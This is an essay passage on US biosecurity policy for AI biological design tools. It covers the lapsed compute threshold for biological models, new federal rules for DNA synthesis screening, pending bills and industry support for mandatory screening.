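### A threshold for biology that lapsed

President Biden's 2023 executive order tried to account for the small size of biological models. It required companies to report general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A run of 10^23 FLOP would take 32 modern AI chips about three months, which many universities could afford.

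Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A model the size of Evo 2 passes that threshold after about 420 billion tokens, and Evo 2 was trained on several trillion. Arc Institute released it in February 2025, a month after Trump rescinded the order.

Even if the order had survived, it would have missed most of the field. Many tools use far less than 10^23 FLOP, and fine-tuning an existing model takes very little. The word "mainly" also excluded general models that learn a lot of biology along with everything else. If data limits these tools more than computing does, a rule about which sequences a developer uses might better identify the risky ones. The order was still useful because, in setting a lower threshold, it recognized that one number can't fit every kind of model.

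No American rule has replaced it. In July 2026, the White House issued a policy that stops federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy applies when a researcher plans to create a dangerous agent designed on a computer. Purely computational work remains allowed, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". An interagency group will monitor how AI and biology develop together. The policy restricts work in the laboratory, where a design becomes a physical danger, and leaves the design tools almost unregulated.

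### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Many scientists order DNA from companies that make it to specification. These companies can check whether an order resembles part of a known pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The checks work the same way whether the customer got the idea from a closed model, an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, or a textbook, so they don't depend on AI developers keeping control of their models.

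Nucleic acid synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily in the mid-2000s, after scientists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus chemically (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In April 2024 the US government made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace those rules (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

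The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that approved software has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

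The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide, and a future president could change the policy.

Several biologists told *Science* about both progress and gaps in the new US rules on synthetic DNA (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed it, but thought some important terms were still vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that machines already in use are exempt and that synthetic DNA isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals,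 which would also help against natural outbreaks.

AI design tools could make screening harder, because software that checks for known dangerous sequences may miss new ones. NTI therefore wants Congress to have NIST test screening software against sequences designed by AI.

Support for a broader law is unusually wide. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make DNA signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (FAI, 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*). The DNA companies' support is more persuasive because they would bear a good deal of the cost, while the AI companies would bear little. The DNA companies may also want a law that binds competitors who currently skip the checks.

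Bipartisan bills are pending in the House and the Senate. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would cover every supplier that sells to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep access to the American market.

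The November policy takes full effect in October 2027. Open-weight models have matched closed models in general ability and hacking after 3 to 10 months. If the same lag held in biology, a dangerous ability that a closed model gained today would reach open-weight models between March and October 2027, before or just as the policy took full effect. The lag in biology could be longer or shorter. The rules would still not cover privately funded buyers unless Congress had passed a law by then.
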